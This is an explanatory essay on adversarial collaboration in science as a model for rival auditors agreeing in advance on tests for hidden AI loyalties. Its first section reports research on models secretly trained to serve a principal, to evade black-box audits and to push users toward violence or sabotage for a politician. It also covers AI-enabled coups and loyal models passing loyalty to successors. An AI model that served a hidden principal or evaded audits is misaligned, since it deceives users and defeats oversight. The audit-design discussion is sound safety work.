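# Adversarial Collaboration in Science as a Model for Agreeing in Advance on Evidence of Hidden AI Loyalties

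## What is an adversarial collaboration, and what is a hidden loyalty?

An AI model has a hidden loyalty when someone has deliberately trained it to favour a particular person, company or state without disclosing this. Auditors look for such loyalties by questioning the model, setting it tasks and, where they have access, examining its internal workings. Suppose two auditors who distrust each other read the same 2,000 transcripts from a model. One works for the company that built it, the other for a government that suspects the company. In 31 of the transcripts, the model recommends a contractor that the company's chief executive owns. The government's auditor concludes that the model is loyal to the chief executive. The company's auditor replies that the contractor is the largest in its market and that any model would recommend it about as often. Reading more transcripts will not settle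 the disagreement, because neither auditor wrote down beforehand how many recommendations would indicate loyalty or what baseline to compare them with.

Researchers can reach different results from the same data even without a quarrel. Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts independently rework the data behind it. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original study within a narrow margin. 74% reached the same conclusion, and another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive. The two auditors disagree in a similar way, since one sees an effect in the data and the other sees none.

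### Agreeing on the test first

An *adversarial collaboration* is joint research in which people who disagree design a test together and state beforehand what each result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman began the practice in 2001, according to the introduction to his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* reports that he was tired of debates in which scholars talked past each other and cited only the evidence that suited them. The Adversarial Collaboration Project, which supports scholars doing such work, sets out three duties. Each side must describe the other's position in terms the other accepts. The two sides must then design a test that both consider fair and that both agree beforehand could change their minds. Finally, they must publish the results together, whatever the outcome.

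Ana says she can taste the difference between expensive and cheap coffee, and her flatmate Ben does not believe her. If they design a blind tasting together, they are running an adversarial collaboration.

They write down the plan, date it and leave it with the landlord, so Ana cannot claim afterwards that only the morning cups counted. Their document is a *preregistration*, a dated, frozen record of predictions, methods and criteria that researchers make before they collect or analyse the data. It guards against reporting only the outcomes that came out well, and against hypothesising after the results are known, a practice that *Designing, conducting, and reporting reproducible animal experiments* describes.

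Under the plan, Ana wins if she identifies at least fifteen of the twenty cups. This is a *pass or fail criterion*, a written rule for which results count as a success or failure of a prediction. Such rules often contain a number that somebody simply had to pick. In *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom*, an adversarial collaboration about "cancellation" on campus, one side preregistered 20% support for restrictions as the level it would call problematic, a figure the paper describes as somewhat arbitrary.

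A *neutral team* is a group of people committed to neither side who collect the data, analyse them or arbitrate. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known adversarial collaboration, a test of two theories of consciousness in which neutral teams collected and analysed all the data.

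Everyone also assumes that Ana does not have a cold. This is an *auxiliary assumption*, an extra assumption that researchers need to derive a testable prediction from a theory, and that they can blame if the prediction fails. If Ana gets nine cups right, she may blame the result on a blocked nose. Joint testing can create more such excuses. As *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* explains, an experiment meant to distinguish several theories needs a prediction from each of them, and if a theory barely covers the subject, its proponents have to bring in auxiliary assumptions to produce one. They then have little confidence in that prediction and lose little if it fails.

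### Why one side's preregistration is not enough

Ana could have preregistered a tasting without Ben. Suppose she publishes a plan with ten cups and a pass mark of six, and follows it exactly. Someone guessing every cup would pass 38% of the time. If Ben had written the plan alone, he might have required ten out of ten, and a taster who gets four cups in five right on average would fail 89% of the time. Both plans are public and honest, but each favours its author. If the two negotiate, they have a reason to lengthen the test. With twenty cups and a pass mark of fifteen, a guesser would pass about 2% of the time and the good taster about 80%.

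Ana's solo plan lacks what the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo calls a *severe* test. A claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. In *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations (i)*, Mayo (2025) notes with approval that advocates of adversarial collaboration have adopted this idea.

Preregistration by one side still does some good. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* (Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that preregistered studies in psychology report considerably smaller effects than other studies, as one would expect if preregistration curbs the habit of trying many analyses and reporting the best. But that side still chooses the test. *Keep your enemies close* (Clark and colleagues, 2022) argues that open-science rules cannot stop researchers from picking definitions and measures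 that protect a favoured theory from rejection. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) adds that a team without competing interests may choose poor measures in good faith, because nobody on it has a reason to object.

In *not quite adversarial collaboration*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) lists five ways a study can go wrong. Preregistration helps with selective reporting, data-recording errors and confusion about how the experiment was run. Researchers can catch an unsuitable statistical analysis by trying it on simulated data. Neither remedy fixes a failure of identification, where something other than the supposed cause could have produced the result. For that problem, Gelman wants expert outsiders who are not already committed to the result, but he sees no advantage in calling them adversaries.

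The contractor's 31 recommendations pose this kind of identification problem, since either loyalty or market share could produce them. Gelman may be right that a disinterested expert would spot the alternative. But an outsider's help does not ensure that the losing side will accept the result, and here Davis-Stober and colleagues make the better case for bringing in opponents. They observe that writing down an arbitrary auxiliary assumption makes it visible but no less arbitrary. When proponents and opponents of a theory settle the assumptions, design and analysis together, they give up some of the researchers' freedom to choose what suits them and some of the opponents' freedom to dismiss the evidence afterwards, and two auditors who distrust each other need both limits.

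### Hidden loyalties

Most of the research literature calls a hidden loyalty a "secret loyalty". Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, called the *principal*, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper, adds the condition that somebody caused the model to behave this way on purpose.

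Each part of the definition excludes a different kind of behaviour. A model that promotes its maker's products because it follows published instructions has an open loyalty. Kwon and colleagues think regulation, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to handle such loyalties. A model that accidentally becomes broadly malicious through training, which researchers call emergent misalignment, serves no principal. Favouritism can also appear without anyone planting it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports an experiment in which eight frontier models acted in the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, and attributes this to the reporting relationship itself.

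Intent is the hardest condition to establish. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4, and the individual was Elon Musk, whose company xAI had built it. xAI acknowledged the behaviour in July 2025 and called it an unintended by-product of the model's information about its own origins. Two auditors could agree on what every transcript shows and still disagree about whether the behaviour was intended, and therefore whether it was a hidden loyalty.

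A hidden loyalty may show only in certain circumstances, called its *activation condition*. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 to serve a particular politician. The activation condition was evidence that the user held extreme views which, if acted on, would help that politician. The models encouraged the user to act, even when this meant violence or sabotage, in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition and at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not.

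Kwon and colleagues classify hidden loyalties along two dimensions. *Activation breadth* ranges from a narrow trigger set by the attacker to a model that continually judges whether to act. *Action-space breadth* ranges from one action fixed in advance to any action the model predicts will best serve the principal. The table shows the extremes for an invented freight company, Norvane.

| | Fixed action | Action left to the model |
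|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | When an order contains the code NV-7, the model recommends Norvane. | When an order contains the code NV-7, the model does whatever it judges most useful to Norvane: it may flatter Norvane's bid, delay a rival's or leave a complaint out of a summary. |
| **Wide activation** | Whenever anyone asks about shipping, the model recommends Norvane. | In every task, from drafting contracts to writing software, the model looks for a chance to help Norvane and picks its own means. |

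A model in the top row will look ordinary to an auditor who never types NV-7. The auditor has many chances to catch a model in the bottom right corner, but its favours may have only their beneficiary in common, so there is no single behaviour to count. Dave Banerjee, a researcher on AI security, worries most about loyalties that activate widely or let the model choose how to act, but his example in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) falls somewhere in between. The model in his example is helpful and harmless on 99% of queries, but nudges users towards the North Korean government's framing whenever a conversation touches on Korea, nuclear policy or sanctions. The models that Lamerton and Roger built also belong in the middle, because they activate on a condition that is narrow but more flexible than a code word.

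### What an auditor can see

In a *black-box audit*, the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. In a *white-box audit*, the auditor can also examine the model's internal activity and its weights, the numbers set by training. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) classify both as model auditing, which they distinguish from data auditing, which means checking the training data.

The kind of access matters to anyone drafting criteria, because an auditor acting alone can choose a convenient test, just as Ana could. Lamerton and Roger tried five simple black-box techniques on their disloyal models, including asking the models outright. An auditor who did not know the principal detected nothing with any of them, even when told the activation condition. The company's auditor could therefore preregister a long list of direct questions, ask them all, publish every answer and still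 clear a model that has a hidden loyalty.

The government's auditor can also choose a test that favours their view. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditing tool both the principal and the activation condition, the smallest Qwen model produced loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of audits before anyone had trained it to be loyal. An auditor who preregistered those scenarios without an unmodified model for comparison would wrongly conclude that a model nobody had tampered with had a hidden loyalty.

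### Why the question has come up

Concern about hidden loyalties comes largely from work on how AI could help someone seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the argument in an April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. Anyone seizing a state has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems that obey the person seizing power take over enough of their work, those refusals no longer matter. If a leader had secretly arranged for that obedience, nobody would resist until it was too late to organise.

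Banerjee thinks states and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely culprits. Senior executives have direct access to the training systems and can get around the monitoring. Banerjee also expects the danger to grow once AI systems carry out AI research, because a loyal model could then train the same loyalty into its successors. Banerjee counts roughly 25 high-priority principals, and between 500 and 2,000 if one includes every insider with access to the training systems. Even the longer list is short enough for auditors to test for the names on it.

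Naming the principal also makes the accusation specific enough to write a criterion for. "This model is untrustworthy" is too vague for two auditors to agree on a test. But they could test whether the model recommends the chief executive's company more often than an equally good competitor, and they could agree on the number of trials, the margin and who counts the results before either reads a transcript. Scientists have been making agreements like this for a quarter of a century, with mixed results. Some parts of their practice may not carry over to an audit, where one of the signatories may already know the answer.

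## How do rival researchers agree on a test, and how well has it worked?

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reported three experiments that Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman had designed together because they disagreed about a problem involving a fictional woman called Linda. The paper also gave eight rules for using the method, which Kahneman named adversarial collaboration, and described it as new. The psychologist Edwin Locke then pointed out that he had taken part in a similar project in 1988, and the three researchers acknowledged this in an *Erratum* (2001) a few months later.

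### The procedure, followed through one dispute

The two sides begin by stating their disagreement in words both accept. The disagreement over Linda goes back to the early 1980s, when Kahneman and Amos Tversky described her to participants as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who cared about discrimination and social justice. Most participants judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call the mistake of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone the *conjunction effect*. Kahneman and Tversky thought people were judging probability by resemblance, since Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller.

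Later studies found that the effect shrank or disappeared when researchers asked how many women out of 100 or 200 fitted each description, instead of asking for a probability. Kahneman and Tversky replied that the effect returned when each participant judged only one description and so couldn't compare the two. Hertwig suspected the problem was the word "and", which can include everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". Participants who read "bank tellers and active feminists" that way would be right to give a larger number than for bank tellers alone. Students he had asked in Munich about 1,000 women like Linda estimated on average that 132 were bank tellers, 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists" and only 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

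Kahneman agreed that "and" can be ambiguous but denied that his participants had misread it. He also thought the words "who are" practically told people the answer. The two could now reduce their dispute to whether the effect survives when the wording cannot mean "either".

Next they needed a test for which their predictions differed. The wording "who are" could not provide one, because Kahneman also expected it to eliminate the effect. Hertwig suggested "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he thought nobody would read as "either", and he predicted no effect. Kahneman accepted the phrase but predicted an effect.

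They chose Barbara Mellers as arbiter, a neutral person who collects the data and rules on disagreements. They needed one because, as Kahneman recalled in his lecture, both men really wanted to win and did not entirely trust each other. The arbiter also keeps notes, and Kahneman said the project had taught them how much note-taking was needed to deal with arguments about exactly what each side had predicted.

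The sides then fix the design and the analysis. Each participant would estimate how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description, which varied by group, and, as a filler question, how many were high-school teachers. The effect would count as present if the average estimate for the combined description exceeded the average for "bank tellers" at the 5% significance level, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty. A second story, about an artistic dropout called James who might be a Republican, served as a check.

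Each side should also record, before anyone sees data, what it will conclude from every possible outcome. Kahneman predicted that the phrase "and are" would produce the effect, but a full record would also have stated what he would give up if it did not. Researchers can now submit such a preregistration to a journal as a *registered report*, which the journal accepts based on the plan. In *Adversarial Collaborations*, Clark and Ferguson's exchange with the psychologist Lee Jussim, Jussim quotes a paper that recommends combining registered reports with adversarial collaboration.

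Mellers ran the first experiment with about 108 people in each group. Under the agreement, each man could then propose one more.

| Description of Linda | First experiment: one filler question | Hertwig's experiment: no filler | Kahneman's experiment: five fillers, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Joined with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Joined with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
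| Joined with "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not used |

*Average estimates out of 100 women like Linda, from Mellers and colleagues.*

The first experiment confirmed Kahneman's prediction for "and are", but both men were wrong about "who are". The James question produced no conjunction effect with any wording, so Kahneman's prediction would have failed if they had tested only James. Hertwig then removed the filler question, and the effect vanished for both "and are" and "who are", as he had originally predicted. Kahneman added five filler questions and asked people to rank all the items before estimating, and the effect returned for "and are", so each man's own experiment favored his side.

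The last step is to publish together, with separate comments where the sides still differ. Hertwig and Kahneman agreed that filler questions make people compare items, and that people who are comparing are more likely to show the effect. They could not agree on why. Kahneman wrote that the two experiments with fillers had conclusively rejected the ambiguity explanation. He admitted that the result without fillers was a complete surprise, and suggested, in what he called a post hoc account, that people who see one item alone think about it more carefully. Hertwig accepted that with fillers, ambiguity had mattered less than he had thought, but he considered it too early to rule ambiguity out. He also observed that a researcher could apparently make the effect appear or disappear by choosing the fillers.

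### Kahneman's rules

The three presented their rules as advice that would have improved their own experience, so several of the rules seem meant to fix problems they had run into. Mellers and colleagues explain the reasons for some of these rules, and the project's history suggests the reasons for the others.

| Rule | Fault it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. Propose joint research before writing a critique. If the differences run deep, ask a trusted colleague to arbitrate. | Rounds of attack and reply in which nobody concedes anything |
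| 2. Agree on the details of a first study. Look for results that would shift each side, and have the arbiter record how each would read an unwelcome one. | Quarrels over what somebody predicted or meant |
| 3. If the sides dispute unpublished data, repeat that work within the first study. | An argument that rests on a result only one side believes |
| 4. Accept beforehand that the first study will not be conclusive, and let each side propose another. | A loser who sees a flaw in the test only after the result, and walks away |
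| 5. Commit to one article with everyone as an author. Fix the length of any separate discussions in advance. | Two rival accounts of the same data |
| 6. Give the arbiter control of the data, and the right to publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate. | A veto for whoever dislikes the result |
| 7. Work quickly, to agreed deadlines. | Discord, which delay tends to breed |
| 8. Let the arbiter break ties over where to publish, and warn editors that major revisions may be impossible. | A reviewer who reopens a bargain the two sides have already struck |

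Kahneman later called the fourth rule the key statement in the protocol. It also takes the most time to follow. The rule kept Hertwig in the collaboration after the first experiment went against him on "and are", and his follow-up produced the project's most interesting finding. But it also let each man design a second test after seeing the result of the first, and after three experiments each could still cite one in his favour. Researchers with no deadline can accept this. An auditor who has to say by the end of the month whether a government should use a model would need a limit on further tests and a rule for what to do if their results conflict.

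The sixth rule matters most when one side has power over the other. If the company's auditor could block publication, the government's auditor would have little reason to trust any results that were published.

### A quarrel that came down to instructions

The project Locke had in mind began with two psychologists who kept getting opposite results. Gary Latham found that letting people help set their goals made little difference to their commitment or performance compared with assigning the goals. Miriam Erez found that participation helped. Locke mediated, and the three published four joint experiments in 1988.

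Latham and Erez started by comparing the procedures in their studies. *It Was Science at Its Best*, a retrospective by Christopher Castille for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, lists five differences they thought might explain their conflicting results. Latham's tasks seemed more important to the people doing them. Erez's participants discussed goals in groups of five or six, while Latham's dealt with a single supervisor or experimenter. Half of Erez's participants had set their own goal before receiving another. Erez worked in Israel, a more collectivist society than the United States or Canada, where Latham worked. The two also gave different instructions, which neither had fully described in print. Latham thanked people, explained who had commissioned the work and told them the goal was difficult but attainable, while Erez told them what score to reach and how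 many minutes they had.

Latham and Erez each designed two of the experiments, and research assistants ran them at the universities of Washington and Maryland. The main cause of the conflicting results was a difference in instructions. Erez had been comparing participation with a curt order, and participation worked better. Latham had been comparing it with an order that came with a friendly explanation, which the three called "tell and sell", and this worked as well as participation. Task importance, group discussion and cultural values explained little or none of the conflict. Some other procedural details, such as how hard the goals were, affected people's commitment but not their performance.

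This success came largely from the conversation before the experiments. Latham and Erez thought of several of the suspected causes only when they met, because published methods sections leave out details that each of them took for granted. Two auditors who get different results from the same model might also discover a difference in procedure that neither had thought to report. For example, one may have told the model that it was advising a public agency, while the other gave it no role.

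It also helped that both researchers could be right about their own data. Each had to admit only that they had tested something narrower than they thought, not that they had made a mistake. The three still disagreed on some points, and the paper ends with a separate comment from each.

### Two findings in one set of data

Rival researchers do not always need a new experiment. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' emotional well-being, meaning how they felt from day to day, rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. Satisfaction with life as a whole, by contrast, was closely tied to income in their findings, as *The Money Buffer Effect in China* notes. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth used more than 1.7 million reports that some 33,000 employed adults had made on their phones during the day, and found no plateau in happiness. Average happiness kept rising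 with the logarithm of income. On that scale, going from $50,000 to $100,000 is the same size step as going from $100,000 to $200,000.

Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked on the problem together, with Mellers again as arbiter, and published *Income and Emotional Well-Being: A Conflict Resolved* in 2023. The key was that Kahneman and Deaton had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Most people say yes when asked if they were happy, so the answers separate unhappy people from everyone else but don't show how happy everyone else is. In effect, the 2010 study had measured unhappiness. If so, the plateau should also appear in Killingsworth's data, but only among the least happy people.

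To look for it, the three ranked people at each income level from least to most happy, rather than comparing averages. They then tracked how happiness at particular positions in the ranking changed as income rose. At every position they examined, happiness rose with the logarithm of income up to $100,000. Above that, it flattened out at the lower positions but kept rising at the higher ones, fastest among the happiest people. Neither pattern showed in the average because the two roughly cancelled out.

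Both sides could accept this because it explained why each had got its result. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, call the attempt to resolve the dispute laudable but object to the joint paper's claim that the suffering of the unhappy group diminishes as income rises to $100,000. The unhappiest people on $40,000 and the unhappiest people on $90,000 are different people. To conclude that more money would relieve the first group, one has to assume that the two groups don't differ in other ways, such as health, and that people keep roughly the same place in the happiness ranking when their income changes.

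The objection undermines the idea that a claim must be sound if two opponents have both signed it, though it doesn't challenge the reconciliation as a description of the data. Opponents check each other where they disagree, but they have no special reason to question an assumption they share. Two auditors could likewise agree on a baseline model for comparison and both fail to notice that it was trained on the same data as the suspect model.

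### A disagreement about the future

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute used adversarial collaboration to examine how likely AI was to cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, a question that no experiment could answer. It brought together eleven people who were concerned about the risk, all specialists in the subject, and eleven sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and revising their forecasts, and the institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

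The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% at the start to 20% by the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. This left a gap of about twenty percentage points.

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. Hertwig and Kahneman took the same step when they settled on "and are", but here each group had to say how far a given answer would move it. Good cruxes are hard to find because they are useful only if the two sides disagree about the near future as well as the distant one. Suppose a concerned forecaster, whose forecast for 2100 is 20%, thinks a certain warning sign is 80% likely to appear by 2030, and would move to 22% if it did and 12% if it did not. Weighted by their chances, those two figures must average 20%; otherwise the forecaster should already have moved. A sceptic who thinks the sign only 10%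 likely might go from about 0.1% to 1% if it appeared, and stay near zero if it did not. The gap between them, now about 20 points, would be 21 points if the sign appeared and about 12 if it did not. An onlooker who gave the sign even odds would expect the gap to shrink to between 16 and 17 points. But if both forecasters thought the sign equally likely, they would expect the gap in 2030 to be the same as it is now.

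On the whole, the two groups did not disagree enough about the near future. One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer could be expected to close the gap by about one percentage point, or 5%. A demonstration of such abilities would worry the sceptics, who were not persuaded by theoretical arguments, while several more years without one would reassure the concerned. But the groups mostly cared about different questions. Progress in aligning AI with human intentions mattered most to the concerned, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

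The institute pointed to different expectations about the long run and broader differences in worldview as reasons for the disagreement. It found moderate evidence against the idea that the two groups had not engaged with each other's arguments. When it asked about a wider set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics.

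Hertwig and Kahneman could find a phrase on which their predictions differed because each had a theory about how people would read it. The forecasters' views about the end of the century implied little about 2030. Opposed auditors will find it easier to agree on a test if they disagree about what a model does now. If the government's auditor believes only that the model will betray its users at some decisive moment years from now, there may be no test this year on which the two auditors would predict different results.

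### Do the adversaries change their minds?

Kahneman said that, to a good first approximation, "people simply don't change their minds about anything that matters." He had reached this view long before Linda, while he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, were studying how people perceive moving objects. They disagreed about the role of attention. Kahneman would design an experiment, and Treisman would agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would within minutes find a plausible reason why it fitted her theory. Eventually she designed a test of his theory, the result went against him, and he did the same. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because people seemed to become so much cleverer once they had an unwelcome result to explain.

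He thought the explanation was simple. Before a test, people reason forward from their theory to a result. If the theory leads to that result only with an extra twist, they are unlikely to think of the twist, so they concede that the result would count against them. Once they know the result, they can work backwards to a twist that would produce it. They do this honestly, believing their only mistake was agreeing to a test that proved nothing.

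Participants give a milder account. Isch and colleagues surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, but most also rated the result better than their other research, and nobody rated it worse. All but two said they would do it again, although nine of those 27 would want the right partner or question.

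The third of participants who reported a change of mind are weaker evidence against Kahneman than they seem. No one in the survey said that the results had favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their adversary had not moved far enough. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted thorough defeat. Scholars who reported movement said that both sides had shifted about equally or that their opponent had come closer to them. That may partly reflect the results, since an arbiter of several projects told the researchers that both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand, but it also looks a good deal like Kahneman's 15 points.

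Self-reports cannot separate these explanations. The forecasting project is better evidence because it recorded participants' estimates of the risk before and after eight weeks of argument. Its results fit Kahneman's view better than the optimists'. Even the people who changed their estimates most still put the risk more than a hundred times higher than their opponents did.

Kahneman also learned from his own experience that a person can give up evidence and keep the belief it supported. One chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, his popular book on judgment, relied on studies of "behavioural priming", such as one in which people walked more slowly after thinking about old age. When other researchers discredited many of these studies, he publicly retracted the chapter, yet he could not name one important opinion about the mind that he had changed as a result. An auditor might likewise concede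 that a model passed every agreed test but remain as suspicious of the company as before. The criteria can still be useful if that auditor has signed a statement that the model passed.

### What onlookers gain

If adversaries rarely change their minds, the value of adversarial collaboration has to lie in how it helps other people, and Kahneman believed it does help them. He thought an opponent pushes for the tests that a researcher would rather avoid. By the time of his lecture, he had taken part in three experimental collaborations, and each gave messy results and proved both sides wrong about something. This disappointed him at first, but he came to see it as desirable, since neither side was going to concede anyway. Onlookers could then see whether a theory was improving in response to difficult results or just being defended with excuses, even if its author could not.

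His main example does not quite support this. He said that priming researchers never conceded, but that graduate students learned not to build their careers on the subject. That happened because outsiders repeated the experiments and found no effect, without any joint test by the two camps.

The Linda dispute is a better example. In 2021 Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the joint study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the conjunction effect for Linda and no support for Hertwig's ambiguity explanation, but they found no effect for James. FORRT, a group that keeps an atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed under the original paper's title. Even so, researchers outside the dispute could use a design both men had approved to make progress on one of the questions the two had left open. Similarly, Rohrer and Wenz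 had one joint analysis to criticise instead of what might have been two rival ones.

This suggests a different standard for an audit. The people who need to know whether a model has a hidden loyalty are mostly the officials deciding whether to buy it, and perhaps a regulator or a court, rather than the auditors. The criteria work if those people can tell from the signed record what each side agreed to and what the results were, even if one auditor still objects.

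### Which disputes get this far

Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, who founded the Adversarial Collaboration Project, want the method to become routine. With two colleagues in *Keep your enemies close*, they argue that too many scholars do research to win arguments, so contradictory claims can go unresolved for decades. Because individual researchers are often reluctant to take part at first, they propose building the method into peer review. Kahneman similarly wanted editors to require critics and their targets to make a good-faith effort at joint work. Clark also wants employers and funders to reward adversarial collaboration. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) attributes the problem to a system that rewards novelty, protects researchers' territory and gives people little reason to publish null results.

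The case for adversarial collaboration is strongest on the design of tests. Arbiters told Isch and colleagues that they could see what each team would have done if left alone, and that those choices would often have led to confident and contradictory conclusions. Hertwig's and Kahneman's follow-up experiments are a small example of this. The evidence that the method settles disputes faster than ordinary science is much weaker. Even Isch, Tetlock and Clark, two of whom run the organisation that promotes the method, describe its promise as still almost entirely theoretical.

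The track record also covers only researchers who volunteered. In 2022 Isch and colleagues searched for published adversarial collaborations and, with a few additions, ended up with 18 projects and 87 people. Nobody who had started a collaboration and failed to finish it answered their questions. The team also suspects that scholars who doubt their own theories are the least likely to agree to a test. If so, disputes with a clear loser never reach a test, which makes the lack of admitted defeats less surprising.

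Those who do take part often get on well to begin with. Castille thinks it essential that collaborators not dislike each other. Chris Ferguson, a psychologist who has done a couple of these projects, says in an exchange with Clark that they work best between people who like each other and are curious whether they are wrong. He points out that in many fields the rivals have spent years trying to destroy one another, and he doubts that they would volunteer to spend several more working together. Allies can also make collaboration harder. Kahneman spent six or seven years writing a paper with Gary Klein, an admirer of expert intuition, and both had to overcome objections from their own camps.

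Jussim accepts most of this, but regards it as a practical difficulty, not an objection in principle. He disagrees with Kahneman's claim that published criticism is a waste of effort, because some mistakes are not empirical. His example is a paper that counted Stalin and Castro as conservatives because they had tried to hold on to power. No experiment could refute that classification. Two auditors who disagree about whether an undisclosed commercial preference amounts to a "loyalty" would likewise have to settle the question by argument before designing any test.

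Auditors on opposing sides may not like each other. The nearest precedent is probably Kahneman and Hertwig, who distrusted each other and found the work quite unpleasant at times, but finished it with the help of an arbiter and many notes, and stayed cordial afterwards. But when the theorists of consciousness signed a promise to take unwelcome results seriously, Kahneman predicted they would break it.

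## What did the rival consciousness theorists agree in advance, and what did the test find?

The promise that Kahneman doubted was made as part of Cogitate, the project that tested integrated information theory (IIT) against global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT). Both theories try to explain why some brain activity comes with an experience, such as seeing a face, while much of it does not. Their explanations have little in common and point to different parts of the brain.

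### Why one theory points to the back of the brain and the other to the front

GNWT, whose chief architect is the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, treats consciousness as the sharing of information across the brain. Many local circuits process sights and sounds in parallel without awareness, and only a tiny part of this information gets through a bottleneck (Quanta Magazine, *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved*, 2023). About a quarter of a second after a picture appears, information about it can set off a surge of activity, or *ignition*, in the workspace, a network of neurons with long connections (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, 2023). The workspace amplifies the information and broadcasts it to other systems in the brain. According to the theory, being conscious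 of the picture is this broadcast. Workspace neurons lie in several regions but especially in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, which exchanges signals with many distant areas. If the theory is right, researchers should be able to tell from prefrontal activity what a person is seeing.

IIT, the theory of the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, begins with experience instead of the brain. It lists five properties that every experience is supposed to have. For example, an experience is unified, meaning it can't be broken down into independent parts, and specific, meaning it is this experience and not another. Proponents then ask what physical system could have matching properties, and they answer that it is a set of units, such as neurons, whose effects on one another are more than the separate parts could produce. A quantity called phi measures this, and according to the theory, consciousness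 belongs to the set of neurons with the highest phi. Proponents think these neurons lie mainly in a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex, because neurons there are connected in a grid-like way. They also hold that an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects among those neurons, so the neurons should stay active for as long as the experience lasts.

Researchers cannot easily test phi or the workspace's computations directly, so Cogitate tested claims about where and when brain activity occurs, which depend on auxiliary assumptions. Melloni and colleagues describe IIT's claim about the hot zone as an auxiliary prediction. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists on either side could respond to bad results by changing their theory's anatomical claims and keeping its core.

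### What the two sides agreed

Talks began in Seattle in March 2018. Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, who led the project and belonged to neither camp, spent the following months designing experiments with the theorists. Dehaene represented GNWT, and Tononi, Christof Koch and Melanie Boly represented IIT. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded Cogitate as the first in a series of such collaborations.

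The group found five points on which the theories' predictions differed, and designed two experiments around them. The results published in 2025 come from the first experiment, which tested three of the five. In the second, people play a video game while faces and objects appear in the background, so that researchers can compare the ones players noticed with the ones they missed.

The theorists endorsed the predictions before anyone collected data. The protocol of Melloni and colleagues includes a chart that marks possible outcomes green if they support a theory, red if they count against it, and yellow if they are negative but might be due to the limits of the methods. Including yellow was honest, because a missing signal can result from a wrong theory or a poor instrument, but it also left the two sides room to argue over those results.

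The group ranked the predictions by how central they were to each theory and how well the available methods could test them. IIT's prediction that information about a picture would be easiest to read from the back of the brain was not critical, because the theory concerns information as it exists for the brain itself, not what an outside observer can extract. The prediction that activity in the back of the brain would last as long as the experience mattered much more to IIT. For GNWT, the protocol treated whether information was present in the prefrontal cortex as the most critical test in the first experiment.

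The neutral teams collected data at two or three laboratories per method and were separate from the theorists, with at least one exception. The consortium's list of contributions, published with Ferrante and colleagues' paper, names Boly both as a proponent of IIT and as the principal investigator at Wisconsin, one of the sites that recorded from electrodes in patients' brains. Other people collected the data there, and nothing suggests that her role affected the data. Still, two auditors who distrusted each other would probably want their agreement to state any such arrangement and the reason for it.

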